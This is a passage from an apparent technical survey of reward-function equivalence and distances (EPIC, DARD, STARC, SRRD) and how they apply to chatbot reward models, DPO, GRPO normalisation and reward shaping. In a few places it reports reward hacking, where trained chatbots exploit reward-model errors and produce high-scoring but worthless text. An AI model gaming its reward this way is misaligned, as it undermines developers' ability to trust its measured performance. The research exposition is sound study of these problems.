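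DARD still recognises equivalent rewards despite the change of class, since Wulfe and colleagues prove that shaping a reward leaves its transformed version unchanged. They acknowledge that the last term can use unrealistic transitions, but argue that in physical environments these are short jumps between nearby states, where learned rewards are usually still reasonable. Their experiments mostly support this. However, they give no regret bound for DARD, and the transformed reward is not safe to train on.

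### STARC

EPIC and DARD are designed to remove shaping but not next-state redistribution, which also preserves the policy ordering when the dynamics are fixed. *STARC*, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, defines a family of distances that remove both. The first step can use any linear rule that changes a reward only by shaping and redistribution and gives two rewards the same representative exactly when they differ only in these ways. The second step can measure length with any norm, and the third can measure distance with any norm or anything within constant factors of one. Two rewards then have distance zero exactly when they order all policies the same way in the given environment.

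A practical choice for the first step is value-adjusted levelling (VAL),

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)],

where V is the value of any fixed policy and the average is over the next states S′ that can follow action a. This is the zero-value rule from earlier, followed by averaging over outcomes. It doesn't require the transition probabilities themselves, only the ability to sample from them.

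The regret bounds cover all policies, not just optimal ones. Suppose the second reward rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Switching from π₁ to π₂ may then lower the return under the first reward, but by no more than

U × (best return − worst return) × d,

where d is the STARC distance, both returns are under the first reward, and U is a constant for the environment. There is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some switch of this kind costs at least L × (best return − worst return) × d. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors.

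The original and penalised rewards show how demanding this kind of regret is. Take a policy that commits at the start, with probability 4/7 to going to B and staying there, and with probability 3/7 to alternating. Its return from A is 8/7 under the original reward and 0 under the penalised one. The penalised reward therefore rates it no higher than never leaving A, which has return 0 under both. Switching to that policy loses 8/7 of a possible 4/3, or 86% of the range, even though the two rewards have the same optimal policy. (Other policies that behave consistently over time can achieve the same returns as the mixture.)

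The bounds assume finitely many states and actions, and their constants can make them loose. They also hold for only one environment at a time, whereas EPIC's bound covers many.

*STARC*'s main criticism of EPIC is that the EPIC distance between two rewards can be small even when optimising one causes the largest possible regret under the other. Suppose one reward in the two-state world gives 1 for choosing "move" in A and landing in B, and the other gives −1. Both also give 1,000 for choosing "stay" in A and landing in B, which never happens, and 0 for everything else. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, but with uniform distributions their EPIC distance is below 0.001, because the 1,000 dominates both representatives. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds, because it is proportional to the length of the reward, which the 1,000 also inflates. *STARC* argues for measuring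 the loss as a share of the return at stake, which EPIC doesn't bound.

EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that order policies identically under all dynamics. The proof uses the pair described earlier, which swaps the rewards 1 and ε between one action's two outcomes.

How serious the first criticism is depends on what the distance is used for. If "stay" might one day move the agent from A to B, the shared 1,000 would matter most, and EPIC's low distance between the two rewards would be appropriate. If the dynamics will not change, the shared 1,000 is irrelevant and a STARC distance is the better choice.

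### A test of 222 distances

*STARC* compares the methods in 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95. Each action has about five likely next states. For each pair of random rewards, often with random shaping added, the paper compares the first reward with 16 points on the line from it to the second. Without these intermediate rewards, nearly all the pairs would be unrelated. This gives 49,152 comparisons, though those along one line are not independent of each other.

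For each pair of rewards, they measured regret, the return an agent loses by following the optimal policy for the wrong reward, as a share of the range of possible returns, and averaged it over both directions. They then correlated regret with 222 distances, each combining one of six options for the first step (including doing nothing) with various norms for the other two steps.

The MinimalPotential option finds the smallest reward that shaping alone can reach. The paper does not connect this option with divergence, but MinimalPotential's optimiser appears to minimise the same norm that the second step uses. With the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), the smallest reward in a shaping class is the divergence-free one, so MinimalPotential gives the divergence-free representative with equal weights on all 4,096 transitions, including the impossible ones. With the L1 norm, which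 adds up absolute values, MinimalPotential gives a different reward.

The table gives the correlations with regret when the second step uses the L2 norm. In the last column, the third step weights each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions don't count towards the distance.

| First step | L2 distance | Probability-weighted L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| VAL (removes shaping and redistribution) | 0.856 | 0.856 |
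| Zero value under the uniform policy | 0.782 | 0.828 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.826 |
| Divergence-free, equal weights | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |

The divergence-free version ranked about 29th out of 222 at its best. It did much better than leaving shaping in, no better than EPIC, and clearly worse than VAL.

The tie with EPIC is weak evidence about which rule is better. The rewards were independent random numbers for each transition, so before any shaping, the average reward over the 128 transitions out of a state was close to the average over the 128 into it. Both rules therefore subtract nearly the same potential, and their representatives typically differ by less than a tenth of their length. The rules would differ more clearly on a structured task, where some states are systematically better to enter than to leave.

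The test also didn't use the divergence-free rule's main advantage. Jenner and colleagues leave impossible transitions out of the graph, but in this test, such transitions made up more than four fifths of those used to fit the potential. Excluding them in the third step alone raised the correlation from 0.778 to 0.814. The comparison with VAL is more informative because redistribution was a real problem in these environments, where each action had several likely outcomes with unrelated rewards and only VAL averaged over them.

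The other two steps also mattered. Without rescaling, no distance had a correlation above 0.34. VAL improved to 0.873 with the L1 norm in both steps, and EPIC fell to 0.052 with one badly matched pair of norms. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from combining the zero-value rule, without averaging over outcomes, with a probability-weighted distance. This weighting reduces the influence of unlikely outcomes, which may have much the same effect as removing redistribution.

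A smaller test on a simulated robot arm shows how hard these distances are to estimate by sampling. The true reward and a shaped copy of it should have had distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distances from the true reward were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, out of a maximum of 2. The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but their values are not reliable. The paper suggests that the likely cause is noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute values.

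### When the data cover few transitions

Developers often have only a sample of transitions and their rewards. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show how this affects EPIC in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. In a 10 by 10 grid with four possible moves, an agent can make fewer than 400 distinct transitions, while EPIC averages over at least 10,000 pairs of states. The standard sample estimate of EPIC divides each sum of rewards by the number of transitions full coverage would give, so every missing transition counts as a reward of zero.

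One experiment tested how missing transitions affect the removal of shaping, using eight states and one action, which makes 64 transitions. Every transition had reward 1 plus random shaping, so removing the shaping should always give the same result. Over 1,000 trials, the standard deviation of one transition's reward after EPIC's transformation was 0 with full coverage, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. DARD varied less, but it uses only transitions near the one it is transforming, so its result depends heavily on which of these the sample includes.

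Their own method, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), combines DARD's use of realistic next states with EPIC's average over the whole sample. Each random state in such a formula leaves some shaping behind, so they add four more terms to cancel it:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

Here S₁ follows s′, S₂ follows s, S₃ is any state from which a sampled transition starts, S₄ follows S₃, S₅ follows S₁ and S₆ follows S₂. Only the last two terms pair states that may have no transition between them. The sample will usually contain some of the transitions these terms need, because S₂ is also a possible value of S₃, and S₁ is a possible value of S₄.

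Unlike DARD's formula, this one has no term that depends on both s and s′. It still doesn't always stay in the shaping class, because the start and end states of transitions can have different distributions.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret for SRRD and report that it outperformed EPIC and DARD when coverage was low, even when regression was used to fill in the missing rewards. Their tests ranged from grid worlds to the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records. In one test, they learned rewards from the behaviour of different agents and used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from. SRRD gave smaller distances between rewards from the same agent, and larger distances between rewards from different agents, than the other methods did. The theoretical argument for SRRD's robustness assumes that the sample contains nearly all the transitions needed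 for the terms in which one state actually follows the other.

They left STARC distances out of their comparison because VAL needs a value function, which they think brings back some of the computation that direct comparison is meant to avoid. That extra computation does matter in large environments, but VAL only has to evaluate one fixed policy, not search for a better one.

### What the divergence-free choice offers

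The divergence-free rule uses only the transitions in its graph, so a learned reward's arbitrary values on impossible transitions cannot affect the distance. Unlike SRRD, it handles missing data by fitting a potential to whatever transitions are available, without averaging over all pairs of states. In Nyanhongo and colleagues' demonstration, every reward is pure shaping, since the constant 1 is shaping too. A least-squares fit would therefore leave a residual of exactly zero on every sampled transition at all three levels of coverage.

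Such a fit can also remove real differences, as the data from the alternating agent showed earlier. When 77% of the 64 transitions are missing, about 15 remain, and the fit can adjust eight potentials to match them.

Before rescaling, the divergence-free rule never moves two rewards further apart. EPIC can, because its projection is not orthogonal. For example, the zero reward and (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) are 0.548 apart, but their EPIC representatives are 0.559 apart. After rescaling, both rules can move rewards further apart. This is unavoidable, because a very small reward and its negative start close together and should end up as far apart as possible.

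Gleave and colleagues also tested an alternative distance, based on the reward closest to Q among all those that shaping and positive scaling can produce from R. The distance is the gap between that reward and Q, divided by the gap that remains when the zero reward replaces R. If the gap is measured with squared differences, this distance is the sine of the angle between the two divergence-free representatives, or 1 if the angle is more than 90 degrees. They searched for the closest reward by gradient descent, which worked poorly. The search put two equivalent rewards 0.58 apart, and one set of comparisons took 31 hours, compared with less than two for EPIC.

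Their results also depended heavily on coverage. In the maze, one of the adversarially learned rewards was 96 times as far from the true reward as the reward learned from comparisons when the transitions came from a random policy, but only twice as far when they came from an expert. For EPIC, the ratios were about 8 and 5. Some of the scores were above 1, which an exact calculation cannot produce, so the search caused some of the error. Solving the linear equations would avoid those errors in a small environment, but would require one equation per state. In a large environment, the potential would again have to be fitted approximately, whereas EPIC only has to average sampled rewards. Even an exact calculation would still depend on the weights.

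The rule's other weakness is that it does not remove redistribution. The two coin-toss rewards from earlier (1 for landing in B, or 1/2 either way) order all policies identically. With unit weights, half the distance between their rescaled divergence-free representatives is 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original and penalised rewards in the world without the coin, which order policies differently, are also 0.51 apart by this measure. This distance therefore cannot distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones when outcomes are random.

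The problem does not arise in a deterministic environment if the graph contains only possible transitions. Redistribution can then change only the rewards of impossible transitions, which the rule does not use. If there are also finitely many states and all of them are reachable, the divergence-free rule satisfies *STARC*'s definition, and both regret bounds apply.

When outcomes are random, the enlarged rule from the previous section, which averages over outcomes first, also satisfies the definition and still needs only one equation per state. If each transition is weighted by its probability, this rule gives the smallest reward that shaping and redistribution can reach. *STARC* shows that smallest representatives give tighter regret bounds, but leaves them out of its experiment because they require too much computation.

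## Rewards learned from comparisons of whole responses

The standard way to train a chatbot on human preferences treats each response as a single decision. The state is the prompt x, the action is the whole response y, and the episode then ends. The prompts come from a fixed distribution that the chatbot cannot influence. A reward model gives each response a score r(x, y), which is also the return because there is only one step.

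People compare two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding any function f(x) of the prompt x to the scores does not change any predicted choice. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that in ordinary uses of the model, such as ranking tennis players, the whole ranking has one free constant. This requires a chain of comparisons linking any two players. No chain links responses to different prompts, so each prompt has its own free constant.

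This per-prompt shift is a case of potential shaping. If the potential is zero at the end of the response, the shaping term for the single step is γ × 0 − Φ(x) = −Φ(x), which is a shift with f = −Φ.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from. Developers therefore penalise the chatbot for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

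KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over responses,

which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β now stands for the strength of the penalty. (Earlier sections used β for how reliably a person picks the better option. That reliability is 1 throughout this section.)

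This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Let

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) and π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

If we substitute this for r in the objective, π_ref cancels and the objective becomes

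β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimal policy.

Adding a per-prompt shift f(x) to the scores does not change this policy. The shift multiplies exp(r/β) by exp(f(x)/β) for every response, and therefore multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the factor cancels in π*.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards (2, 0), the reference policy picks each half the time, and β = 1. Then Z is (e² + 1)/2, or about 4.19, and the optimal policy picks the better response about 88% of the time. Rewards of (12, 10) lead to the same optimal policy.

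### Two ways to fix the shift

The divergence-free rule becomes very simple in this setting. No transition leads into a prompt, so only the outgoing rewards count, and the potential at the end of the response is already set to zero. There is one condition per prompt:

Σ w(x, y) r(x, y) = 0, summed over responses.

The weighted mean reward for each prompt must be zero. With equal weights, rewards of (2, 0) become (1, −1). If the weights are the probabilities under π_ref, this is the zero-mean rule from earlier with π_ref as the reference policy.

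Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, picks a different representative. Their Theorem 1 subtracts β log Z(x), leaving a reward of the form

β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

In the example, β log Z is about 1.434, so the representative is (0.566, −1.434).

Each equivalence class contains exactly one reward of this form, provided the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. To see why there cannot be two, suppose policies π and π′ gave rewards that differed by f(x). Then π′(y | x) = π(y | x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be zero.

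This choice lets developers train the chatbot without a separate reward model. Substituting the DPO form of the reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of a human choice in terms of the policy. Z(x), which would require summing over every possible response, cancels because the two responses share a prompt. Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

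β log Z(x) is also the highest value that the objective can reach. DPO's representative therefore gives every prompt an optimal value of zero once the penalty is included, which makes it a softened version of the optimal advantage. It depends on β, unlike the zero-mean reward.

| β | Amount subtracted | DPO's representative of (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.93 | (0.07, −1.93) |
| 1 | 1.43 | (0.57, −1.43) |
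| 10 | 1.05 | (0.95, −1.05) |

As β approaches zero, DPO's representative approaches the optimal advantage, (0, −2). As β grows, it approaches the zero-mean reward, (1, −1). DPO's rule is also nonlinear. Doubling the rewards to (4, 0) doubles the zero-mean representative to (2, −2), but with β = 1 DPO's representative becomes (0.675, −3.325).

The two representatives have the same optimal policy, but the shift can still affect how well an algorithm learns. Rafailov and colleagues point out that training on a reward without the β log Z(x) correction can make the updates very noisy. Some earlier systems subtracted the score of a human-written response as a rough estimate of the correction.

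### Comparing scores across prompts

The shift matters whenever someone compares scores for different prompts. Suppose one prompt has two responses with scores 2 and 0, and another has two with scores 1 and −1. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses for a training set gets the better response to each prompt. Adding 4 to the second prompt's scores changes no comparison within a prompt, but it raises those scores to 5 and 3, so the developer now keeps both of that prompt's responses and neither of the first prompt's.

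Setting each prompt's mean score to zero removes the arbitrary shift, but it can make such a selection worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this with six reward models on 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. The average rating of these responses was between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When they subtracted each prompt's mean score, estimated from twelve separately generated responses, before selecting, the average rating fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33.

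Centring did harm because some prompts had better responses than others. About a quarter of the variation in the human ratings was between prompts, and centring removed the part of this variation that the scores had captured. Three of the six models had learned from ratings of single responses, which constrain the shift for each prompt. The other three had learned from comparisons, which leave the shifts undetermined, yet centring harmed them at least about as much (0.15 to 0.33, against 0.07 to 0.15). Apparently a network trained on many prompts can learn useful shifts, although the comparisons don't guarantee it.

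A more dependable solution is to collect data on absolute quality. In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on rated responses, varying only one part of the training objective: some models were trained to match each prompt's mean rating, some to match means shuffled between prompts, and some to learn only the differences within a prompt. For the larger of two model sizes, responses selected by models with the correct means were rated 0.118 higher than those selected by models without means, and 0.111 higher than those selected by models with shuffled means. The models without means were slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%), so they would have scored higher on a benchmark that tests only such pairs, despite being worse at selection.

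The effect on a finished chatbot is less clear. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned some models on data selected with the original scores and others on data selected with centred scores, and detected no difference between them.

### Fixed thresholds

A rule such as "reject every response that scores below 0" has the same weakness, because a shift can move all of a prompt's responses above or below the threshold. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of their data. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% in the other half. In a related data set, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. The responses in that data set came from other sources and may have been better, so arbitrary shifts are not the only possible explanation for the higher rates.

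### Combining several reward models

Developers sometimes combine several reward models to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. Because comparisons don't fix the constant added to each model's scores, the combined ranking can be arbitrary. Suppose one model scores two responses (2, 0) and another scores them (0, 1). Taking the lower score for each response gives (0, 0), a tie. Adding 5 to the second model's scores makes them (5, 6), so the minimum is (2, 0) and the first model alone determines the ranking. Subtracting 5 instead makes them (−5, −4), and the second model alone determines the ranking.

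*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) identifies this problem for the minimum and the median. A penalty for disagreement between the models has the same problem, because it counts different shifts as disagreement. Averaging avoids it. In the example, the first response's average is 0.5 higher whatever the shifts are, because they add the same amount to both averages. Averages are still not comparable across prompts, and a model with a larger scale has more influence on them.

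Eisenstein and colleagues fix the shifts by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))² for each pair in the training data. Shifting the scores doesn't change the Bradley–Terry part of the objective, so the penalty alone determines the shift. For a prompt with a single pair, the two best-fit scores add up to zero. These scores are the divergence-free representative with equal weights, although the paper does not describe them that way.

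With the shifts under control, the method of combining the models made little difference in the researchers' experiments, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it. In one test, they used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the picks with the original chatbot's summaries. Summaries picked by the average of five models, pretrained from different random seeds, won 90% of the time, compared with an average of 85.3% for single models.

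No rule for combining scores can remove an error that all the models share. In one experiment, about 8% of the responses in the training data were lists, but after training on an ensemble's scores the chatbot wrote lists about half the time. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation of both results. If the models' errors average out to zero, training on a large enough ensemble gives nearly the same result as training on the true reward, but errors that the models share still affect the result.

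### The scale matters

Multiplying a reward by a positive number preserves the ranking of policies by expected reward but changes the optimal policy under a KL penalty of fixed strength. With β = 1, doubling (2, 0) to (4, 0) raises the probability of the better response from 88% to 98%. Only the ratio r/β appears in π*, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. Under distances that ignore scale, such as EPIC, the two rewards are at distance zero, even though training on them gives different chatbots.

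A larger scale also increases the damage from errors in the reward model, because doubling the model's scores doubles its errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare a chatbot trained on the true reward with one trained on an imperfect substitute, and prove that the gap in true reward between them grows exponentially with the size of the substitute's errors and with 1/β.

A smaller scale can slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the scores among the responses a chatbot is likely to give to the same prompt. A per-prompt shift doesn't change this variance, but multiplying the scores by c multiplies the variance by c². They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the cube root of 1/variance. Dividing all scores by 10 therefore makes this lower bound about 4.6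 times as large, if nothing else changes.

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly but give nearly equal scores to all the likely ones. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can raise the true reward far more slowly than training with a much less accurate one. Some of the proofs assume a simplified chatbot with a separate parameter for each response, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. Because rescaling the scores changes their variance, the researchers normalised them before comparing reward models.

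### Group-relative training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, normalises rewards as it goes. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses and gives response i the advantage

(rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

It then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Subtracting the mean removes any per-prompt shift exactly. The mean is also a baseline of the kind described earlier, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the direction of the average update. Because the mean includes each response's own reward, subtracting it multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G. This scaling does not favour any prompt if all the groups are the same size.

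Dividing by the standard deviation, by contrast, gives some prompts more weight than others. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the chatbot answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The standard deviation in a large group is then √(p(1 − p)), so a small improvement in p counts 1/√(p(1 − p)) times as much as it would without the division. This weight is 2 when p is 0.5, but about 10 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p.

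Both averages are highest when the chatbot solves every prompt, but they can rank less successful chatbots differently. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 1% to 3% and lowers it on another from 50% to 47%. The average success rate falls, but the average of GRPO's measure rises, because the measure increases by 0.148 on the first prompt and decreases by only 0.060 on the second. Such trade-offs are common because one network answers all the prompts.

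When the scores come from a reward model, the division also removes information about how much better one response is than another. A group with scores of 2 and 0 gets advantages of 1 and −1, and so does a group with scores of 0.02 and 0. If there is a separate KL penalty, the effect is similar to using a smaller β for prompts whose responses all have nearly the same score.

Researchers identified the uneven weighting in 2025, when they proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, they found that standard GRPO gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions, and called this a "question-level difficulty bias". The practical effect may be small, at least in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on school mathematics problems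 for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO, which also changes how the algorithm handles response length, reached an accuracy of 52.9% in one run and 54.4% in another, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. Its average lead was smaller than the difference between its two runs.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the size of each update to the local curvature of the objective. One of its experiments draws prompts with probability proportional to their estimated standard deviation, then divides by the standard deviation as usual. The two factors cancel on average, so apart from estimation errors, this keeps the adaptive step without giving any prompt extra weight. The paper also tests dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole batch, which changes the scale but not the relative weights of the prompts within it.

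*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) examines the advantage estimated for each response. If the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, their advantages are zero, so only mixed groups contribute to training. Within mixed groups, the estimated advantage of a correct response to a hard prompt is too low on average, and dividing by the standard deviation does not correct this. Subtracting the mean is still harmless, because without the division, the average update over all groups, including those that contribute nothing, points in the right direction.

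### Changing the reward on purpose

Shifting and rescaling are meant to preserve what the reward model has learned. Some developers instead apply a curved function to the scores, usually to limit reward hacking, in which a chatbot gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model while its responses stay the same or get worse. As shown earlier, a curved function changes the preferences between sure outcomes and gambles, and a chatbot's policy is a gamble over responses.

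One such change, calibration, replaces a score with a win rate. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the calibrated reward of a response as the probability that it scores higher than a random response from the reference policy to the same prompt, with ties counting half. In the running example, (2, 0) becomes (0.75, 0.25), as would (12, 10) or (200, 0), because calibration keeps only the order of the responses and how often the reference policy produces each.

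Calibration can reverse which of two policies is preferred. Suppose a prompt has three responses with scores 0, 1 and 10, and the reference policy picks each one equally often. The calibrated rewards are then 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. A policy that gives the worst response 60% of the time and the best 40% of the time has an average score of 4, compared with 1 for always giving the middle response. But its average calibrated reward is about 0.43, compared with 0.5 for the middle response.

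This is the right change if the goal is to beat the reference policy as often as possible. Balashankar and colleagues also adjust the calibrated reward for chatbots that generate several responses and use only one, such as the one with the highest score. They prove that, for any such procedure, some transformed reward gives the best policy. In their experiments, the adjustment raised the win rate by up to 3–8% over existing methods, and calibration alone reduced reward hacking.

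Monteiro Paes and colleagues object that win rates can hide absolute quality. For example, a response that begins with a refusal and then gives dangerous instructions may beat one that gives them straight away, although both are unacceptable.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a smoother function, Preference as Reward (PAR). PAR subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt and applies the logistic function. The result is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new response would beat the reference. This reward rises steeply at first and then levels off. If the reference response scores 0, raising the new response's score from 0 to 2 increases the reward from 0.5 to 0.88, but raising it from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01. Fu and colleagues justify the levelling off with evidence that high scores are unreliable. The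 reward model's predicted probabilities matched a separate judge's decisions quite well up to about 0.8, but less well above that.

Scores have to be centred before the curved function is applied. Without centring, the logistic function turns scores of (2, 0) into rewards of 0.88 and 0.5, but it turns the equivalent scores (12, 10) into rewards that differ by less than 0.0001. In the experiments, the logistic function without centring did substantially worse than PAR with a single reference response.

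Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and compared it with the same model before this training. The table gives the trained model's win rate, adjusted for length, on a standard benchmark with another language model as the judge.

| Change to the scores | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
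| Map the running minimum to 0 and the maximum to 1 | 67% |
| Logarithm of the logistic function, after centring | 48% |
| Logistic function, after centring (PAR) | 71% |

Without any change, the model's scores kept rising while its responses became nearly worthless. Some were strings of impressive-sounding words, and others were long and did not answer the question.

The table also suggests that much of PAR's benefit may come from scale rather than the curve. The second and fourth methods both subtract one number from the score and divide by another, yet one failed completely and the other came close to PAR. Mapping the scores to between 0 and 1 shrinks them relative to the KL penalty, and strengthening the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. The curve seems to matter more in longer training. When Fu and colleagues doubled the training time, the min–max method's win rate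 fell, while PAR's stayed high.

The benefit also depended on the model and the algorithm. With PPO and the original scores, two of four models collapsed and a third gradually got worse. PAR prevented this in all three, and the fourth was stable without it. PAR had a smaller effect with GRPO. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% with the original scores and ended near 62% with PAR, while DPO reached about 74%. For another model, the original scores did slightly better than PAR (84% against 81%). Fu and colleagues think PAR helps mainly by stabilising the network that PPO uses to estimate values, which GRPO does not have. Another possible reason is that GRPO already divides out the scale of the scores in each group, so PAR can change only their relative spacing. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best version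 of a model reached during training. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training before it gets worse.

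## Rewards for single tokens and steps

A chatbot writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Treating the whole response as one action hides which tokens made it good or bad. A reward for each token or step would show this and give the training algorithm something to learn from before the response ends. But people usually judge only the finished response.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats text generation as a multi-step decision process. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the prefix. A special token ends the response. Developers rarely discount in this setting, so γ is 1 until the discussion of unfinished segments.

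### Prefixes form a tree

Only one path leads to each prefix, because the prefix contains all the tokens on that path in order. This makes potential shaping far more powerful than in the two-state world. For any reward, let Φ(s) be the sum of the rewards on the path from the prompt to s. If a token extends s to s′, its reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Every reward is therefore a gradient, so all rewards belong to one equivalence class, whose divergence-free representative is zero.

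Suppose the prompt is "Would you like some tea?", the first token is "yes" or "no", and the second is "please" or "thanks". A person scores "yes please" 3, "yes thanks" 2, "no thanks" 1 and "no please" 0, and each score is the reward for the response's last token. Let Φ be 0 for the three unfinished prefixes and equal to the score for the four complete responses. Subtracting the gradient of Φ leaves a reward of zero on every token, so the preference for "yes please" is lost.

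Shaping could change which response has the higher total because the potentials of the complete responses were free. If these potentials have to be zero, as the earlier rule for terminal states requires, shaping can no longer do this. The example has six token rewards, and with free potentials at the ends, shaping accounts for all six dimensions. With the ends fixed, only the potentials of the three unfinished prefixes can vary, so shaping accounts for three dimensions and leaves three, which is the number of independent differences between four totals.

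The fork from earlier sections is also a tree, apart from the loops at its two ends, but its representative kept the preference for going left. This is because its discount was 1/2, which made the loops cancel the effect of any potential at the ends. As shown earlier, the loops do not cancel this effect without discounting.

Rafailov and colleagues define two token rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping, without restricting the potential in terminal states. Taken literally, this definition makes all rewards on the tree equivalent. Their main theorem avoids the problem by requiring the value to be zero in terminal states.

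### What comparisons of whole responses leave open

Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons of complete responses determine only the differences between their total rewards. Any assignment of rewards to tokens that keeps those differences fits the data equally well.

Any two such splits differ by shaping with fixed ends. Suppose two token rewards give the same differences between totals, and let D be the first reward minus the second. Every complete response then has the same total c under D. Let Φ(s) be the sum of D on the path to s, minus c. This potential is zero at the end of every response, and its gradient is D.

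The table shows three members of the class for the tea example. The second has zero divergence at each unfinished prefix, with equal weights and the end potentials fixed at zero. The third comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO).

| Token | All reward at the end | Divergence-free, ends fixed | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| "no" | 0 | −0.67 | −1.43 |
| "please" after "yes" | 3 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
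| "thanks" after "yes" | 2 | −0.17 | −0.62 |
| "thanks" after "no" | 1 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| "please" after "no" | 0 | −0.83 | −0.62 |

In every column, the total for "yes please" is 1 higher than for "yes thanks" and 2 higher than for "no thanks". Comparisons between whole responses therefore can't determine which column is right.

### The split that DPO picks

Let V*(s) be the best total that a policy can still achieve from prefix s, after subtracting the KL penalty of strength β. The optimal policy π* satisfies

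β log[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

The right-hand side is potential shaping with V* as the potential, and V* is zero once the response is complete. The log-probability ratio of a token is therefore a valid token reward. It measures how much the token raised or lowered the value of the best continuation. In the example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that picks each token with probability 0.5, V* is 2.05 at the prompt and 2.62 after "yes", so the reward for "yes" is 0.57.

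Training does not change, because the log-probability of a response is already the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Rafailov and colleagues show how to read the trained model as giving a reward to each token. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from an entry-level position to a management one. The model had been trained only on comparisons of whole summaries, yet its token rewards changed mainly at the altered words. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

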